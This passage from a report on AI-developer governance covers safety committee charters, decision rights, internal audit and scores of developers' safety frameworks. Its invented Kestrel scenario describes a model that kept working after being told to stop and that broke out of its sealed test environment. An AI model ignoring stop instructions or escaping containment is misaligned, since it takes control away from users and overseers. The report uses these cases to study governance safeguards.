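Ali and colleagues also found that frequent reorganisations cut the workers off from the knowledge and relationships they depended on, which complicates any plan to fix the problem by restructuring. If Heron's developer moved its cyber specialist into a central team to protect her from the head of research, her bonus would be safer, but she would no longer be in the weekly meeting where she first heard about the hacking exercises.

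## How can a developer write decision rights that hold under pressure?

A developer can make decision rights harder to evade by settling in advance what happens if nobody decides, and by sending any override to directors before it takes effect. A charter (the document that sets out a committee's powers and procedures) cannot make a nervous manager speak up, but it can determine whether a model is released or held back when that manager stays silent. The charter also needs protection from the people it limits, since a rule won't restrain a chief executive for long if she can change it in launch week.

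### What a charter has to settle

The table gives an argument for each of two opposing answers to nine questions.

| Question | One answer, and the case for it | The opposing answer, and the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training, internal use and release, because a model can do harm before customers get it | Release only, so that the committee can study a few decisions properly |
| Membership | Reserved seats for safety and security, so that nobody can fill the committee with people who want to launch | No reserved seats, so that the company can match the members to the model |
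| Appointment and removal | The board must consent, so that members can object without fearing for their seats | The chief executive decides, so that a poor member goes quickly |
| Quorum (minimum attendance) | Safety must attend, so that nobody can hold the vote while its head is away | Any majority will do, so that nobody can block a decision by staying away |
| Deadlock | The chief executive decides, because she can weigh every consideration | A tie counts as a refusal, so that whoever wants the release has to persuade someone |
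| No decision by the deadline | The release goes ahead, so that slow reviewers can't hold up work | The release waits, so that nobody gains by running out the clock |
| Residual risk | One named executive accepts it and can't blame colleagues later | Two must sign, so that one reckless person can't accept it alone |
| Emergency powers | One officer can act alone, because harm can spread within hours | Two must agree, because a mistaken shutdown hurts customers |
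| Amendment | The board must consent, so that nobody can rewrite a rule for one launch | The chief executive decides, so that the rules keep up with the models |

Emergency powers are easier to write if the charter treats stopping and restarting differently. One on-call officer should be able to halt a test or withdraw a model, because a mistaken halt usually does far less damage than an attack. Restarting should go through the ordinary procedure. The emergency order should lapse after, say, three days unless the committee confirms it. Otherwise, a temporary shutdown could give the on-call officer a permanent veto.

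If the committee cannot decide without the safety department's representative, that person can block a decision by staying away. The charter can allow a named deputy to attend instead, and require that the question go to the board safety committee if both stay away twice.

The power to remove committee members probably matters more than the power to appoint them. If the board has to approve removals, a chief executive who appoints an unexpectedly stubborn member can't remove them on her own. But she could still cut their bonus or dismiss them from the company, so she should have to explain either step to the board first. She also has leverage over members who want to be reappointed. Limiting members to a single three-year term would remove that leverage, but the committee would lose people soon after they had learned the work.

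A waiting period would provide much of the protection needed against amendments made under pressure. If a change that loosens the rules takes effect after 60 days and never applies to a model already under review, the chief executive can't use it to get that model launched. Changes that tighten the rules can apply immediately.

Someone also has to decide whether the charter covers a particular model. There were conflicting accounts at OpenAI of whether a new model could skip the joint safety board, so it seems unwise to let the people who want an exemption declare it themselves. The committee's chair could decide doubtful cases in writing within two days.

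### Who recommends, who decides and who checks

A charter can also prevent arguments by defining each person's part in a decision. In 2006 the consultants Paul Rogers and Marcia Blenko published a scheme for this called RAPID. The Harvard Business Review summary of their article lists five roles: someone recommends a course of action, others give input on whether it is feasible, some people must agree before the recommendation goes forward, someone decides, and others perform the work.

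For Heron, the testers might recommend, research and sales might give input, the chief executive would decide and product would perform the launch. The head of security might have to agree that nobody can steal the weights. Bridgespan, which advises non-profit organisations, explains that several people may have to approve a decision but that someone must ultimately have the authority to make it. The five labels do not establish whether the chief executive can go ahead when the head of security refuses to agree, so a safety charter has to specify this.

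Bain & Company, where RAPID originated, later suggested that the article's title, "Who Has the 'D'?", should perhaps have asked about the recommendation or the input instead. That is good advice for a safety committee, because whoever writes the recommendation can influence which options the chief executive sees. The product department may present only two, launching on time or missing the quarter, while a tester might add a limited release.

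RAPID assigns roles in a single decision, while the three lines of defence model, common in banking, assigns continuing responsibilities across a company. Schuett (2022) adapts it to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*. Research and product managers handle the risks their own work creates. Risk and compliance staff help and challenge them. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report to the board.

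The safety team is harder to place. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) puts technical safety and security with the risk staff, who can report to the board or its risk committee. Schuett thinks companies should arguably avoid this, because technical safety teams rarely regard risk management as their responsibility. One solution is to split the team. The people who build Heron's filter would count as part of product, and the people who try to defeat it would join the risk staff, so nobody would judge their own filter.

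Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk. In a 2021 survey of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their companies used it, but this may only show that it has become customary. Critics also point out that risk staff may, without realising it, see only what the business chooses to show them.

Internal audit is supposed to check whether people follow the safety framework in practice or only complete the paperwork. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett explains how it differs from risk management. A chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit advises it on how far to trust that estimate. Auditors can attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. They can also take complaints from employees who don't trust their managers.

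Schuett acknowledges that audits would slow releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Senior managers can also influence auditors informally, and few people know both auditing and AI.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) favour a head of audit inside the company who can bring in outside specialists. The head of audit knows how the company works and can limit who sees its most sensitive material, and the specialists add expertise and credibility. Audits of decision rights are comparatively cheap because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, and once a year is usually enough. A release without a required safety sign-off would justify an immediate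 extra audit.

### How developers' rules score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 developers' published frameworks on 65 criteria. The criteria come from a risk-management framework by Siméon Campos and others, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. For governance, the Campos framework calls for a named owner for each risk, a committee of managers, people who can challenge decisions, audits, board oversight, a culture in which staff speak up, and disclosure.

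The median score for governance was 20%. A company that copied its peers' best provision on every point would have scored 75%, so developers could improve a lot without inventing anything. The table compares some of these scores with the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for governance and accountability.

| Developer | Governance score, Stelling and colleagues | Governance grade, Future of Life Institute |
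|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | B |
| G42 | 38% | Not graded |
| OpenAI | 35% | C |
| Microsoft | 25% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 21% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | F |
| Meta | 15% | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | C− |

The two assessments differ on xAI and Google DeepMind partly because Stelling and colleagues looked only at the commitments in each framework, which a company might not keep, while the Future of Life Institute also considered company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic's 49% appears to be for its policy before the 2026 rewrite, since the scoring refers to the Capability Reports that the company has dropped. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in.

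Most developers scored fairly well on describing how they decide whether to go ahead. They scored worst on having a dedicated risk committee of managers, where the median was zero. The exception was G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, whose governance board consists of two responsible-AI executives, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. None of them runs research or product, which avoids the sharpest conflicts within the board. But the members may know less about the model, and the product department can still lobby the people above them.

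OpenAI scored 90% for having an advisory committee but only 50% for that committee's ability to challenge management, because leadership can decide without it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would give the group something close to a veto, but the chief executive would still choose its members, so their seats would need to be protected first.

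The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of the executives. An earlier version of the company's framework named three councils. According to Stelling and colleagues, the next version replaced them with an "appropriate governance function". xAI also changed "would" to "may" in several of its promises. Both companies may have had good reasons, but neither clearly justified its changes. A charter should come with a log of changes and the reasons for them, like the one Anthropic supplied when it dropped its promise to pause.

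### One dispute under two charters

The following dispute and both charters are invented. Heron's developer plans to launch its next model, Kestrel, on Friday 12 June. In 4 of 100 long test jobs, Kestrel kept working after the user told it to stop. The head of safety wants three more weeks to retrain it, but the head of product wants to keep the launch date. The head of security is undecided because a test of whether Kestrel can escape the sealed environment where customers run it won't finish until 9 June. These three are the committee's voting members, and they have until 5 p.m. on Monday 8 June to decide.

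Under the *open-gate charter*, the launch goes ahead unless two members object by the deadline, and the chief executive can overrule an objection without giving reasons. Under the *closed-gate charter*, the launch waits until two members approve it. The chief executive can override the committee, but the board safety committee must receive her signed, written reasons at least two full working days before the launch. The directors can then halt the launch.

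| Day | Open-gate charter | Closed-gate charter |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 1 June | Product proposes the launch. Safety has a week to find a second objector. | Product proposes the launch and has a week to find a second approver. |
| Wed 3 June | Safety asks security to object. Product suggests waiting for the test result. | Product asks security to approve and offers engineers to finish the test sooner. |
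| Fri 5 June | Product doesn't need to do anything. | Product asks the chief executive to lean on security. |
| Mon 8 June | Security stays silent, so the launch can go ahead. | Security stays silent, so the launch has to wait. |
| Tue 9 June | Kestrel breaks out in 1 of 50 attempts. Security asks the chief executive to reopen the question. | The chief executive sees the same result while deciding whether to override. |
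| Wed 10 June | She can refuse without explanation, or simply not reply. | To keep the date, she must get her signed reasons to the directors by 9 a.m. |
| Thu 11 June | Sales tells customers that Kestrel is coming. | The directors question her and the head of security. |
| Fri 12 June | Kestrel launches. | Kestrel launches only if she signed in time and the directors did not halt it. |

The members hold the same opinions under both charters. With the open gate, product wins by advising a colleague to wait for more data, which sounds responsible, and nobody has to argue that Kestrel is safe. Even if security had objected on Monday, the chief executive could have overruled both members by phone, and an investigator might later find no record of the reason.

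With the closed gate, product has to win security over, so it presses security more directly. The written override also comes under pressure. The chief executive personally accepts the residual risk by signing it, but she might write only that she has considered all views and accepts the risk, and the directors would learn nothing from that. The charter can require her to attach each objection in the objector's own words, answer it, and state what would make her withdraw Kestrel.

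The launch still goes ahead by default if none of the directors reads the file by Friday. The company could require their approval instead, but then a part-time director on a long flight could delay the launch by accident. A reasonable compromise is to have one director on call who must confirm having read the reasons and can halt the launch until the others meet.

A closed gate can also be unfair to product. As long as security remains undecided, the head of safety gets the three-week delay without persuading anyone, and could get another three weeks the same way. The charter should therefore send any blocked release to the directors after a fixed period. It should also require every member to file a position by the deadline, and any undecided member to say what evidence is missing and when it will arrive. Security would then have written "undecided until the breakout test on 9 June", and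 the committee would have noticed that its deadline fell one day too early.

### When the stricter charter does harm

Delaying a launch can reduce safety as well as revenue. Suppose that the model Kestrel will replace gives attackers useful help 40 times a week, and that Kestrel would do so 10 times a week. If all customers would switch at once, a three-week delay means 90 more cases of useful help. The delay could still be right if the retraining prevents something much worse, but the head of safety should have to make that comparison when requesting the delay. The closed gate also shouldn't apply to updates that only fix a flaw or strengthen a filter. An officer on call could approve those, but only if they add no new abilities, so that the product department can't pass off a launch as a repair.

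Written reasons create legal exposure too. If someone used Kestrel in an attack, a victim's lawyers could cite the signed override as proof that the company knew about the danger, so the general counsel might prefer that the executives discuss the decision in person. But a dispute can reach court even if nobody writes the reasons down, as the testimony about OpenAI's joint safety board showed. A record made at the time can also show that the company weighed the evidence honestly. The company can keep confidential legal advice in a separate document and limit the override to the evidence, the objections and the decision.

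Lawyers will probably still make the document's wording more cautious. That is tolerable if the directors can also question the chief executive in person, but much less so if they have only the document.

Committees can also dilute responsibility, so Schuett advises against dividing ultimate responsibility for AI risk between executives. One person should accept the residual risk, even if a committee has to approve the release first. Committee members should also sign their own positions, so that none can later claim to have had private doubts.

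### Records that expose a ceremonial charter

A company can follow every procedure on paper and still leave the danger in place. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-response policies. An auditor who read only those policies might have been satisfied, but the company had also left known security flaws unfixed, and attackers used them in 2017.

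They suggest several tests for AI developers. An auditor can look for documented cases in which the safety framework stopped or substantially changed a decision. The auditor can also read unredacted minutes to see whether a release went ahead with a safety concern unresolved, and compare the company's decisions with its numerical risk limits, if it has any. An especially useful technical check is to confirm that customers received the same version of the model that the safety team tested, since otherwise the committee may have approved a different one.

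The Kestrel dispute suggests some further records to ask for.

| Record | What a working charter tends to produce | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Members' written positions, with the time of filing | Differing views, filed before the meeting | Identical wording, filed after the decision |
| Times when members received the test results | Several days to read them, and follow-up questions | Results sent an hour before the vote |
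| Launch notices and customer contracts | Dates that depend on approval | A firm date promised before the review began |
| Drafts of the recommendation | Changes that follow new evidence | Objections that disappear without explanation |
| Overrides, with proof of delivery to directors | Specific answers to each objection | Stock phrases, or delivery after the launch |
| Exemptions and emergency orders | A few, each with a reason and an end date | Frequent or open-ended ones |
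| Pay, promotions and departures of people who objected | Careers much like their colleagues' | Objectors who lose their seats or leave |
| Log of changes to the charter | Reasons, and a gap before each change applies | A looser rule just before a launch that needed it |

No single warning sign is conclusive. A committee that never blocks anything may be useless, or departments may be fixing problems early because they expect a hard review. Suppose a working committee changes one release in five. It would still have about a 33% chance of leaving five releases in a row unchanged, so such a record from a new committee is only weak evidence of a problem. The chance falls to about 1% for 20 releases in a row, and an auditor should ask why a committee has gone that long without changing one.

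The auditor could also run a drill instead of waiting for a real dispute. Nvidia's framework already provides for regular safety drills, according to Stelling and colleagues. At Heron's developer, the auditor might have a tester report a serious but fictional flaw on the evening before a launch, with one director told in advance to prevent a major mistake. The auditor would then see how long the report took to reach someone with the power to stop the launch, and whether that person did so.
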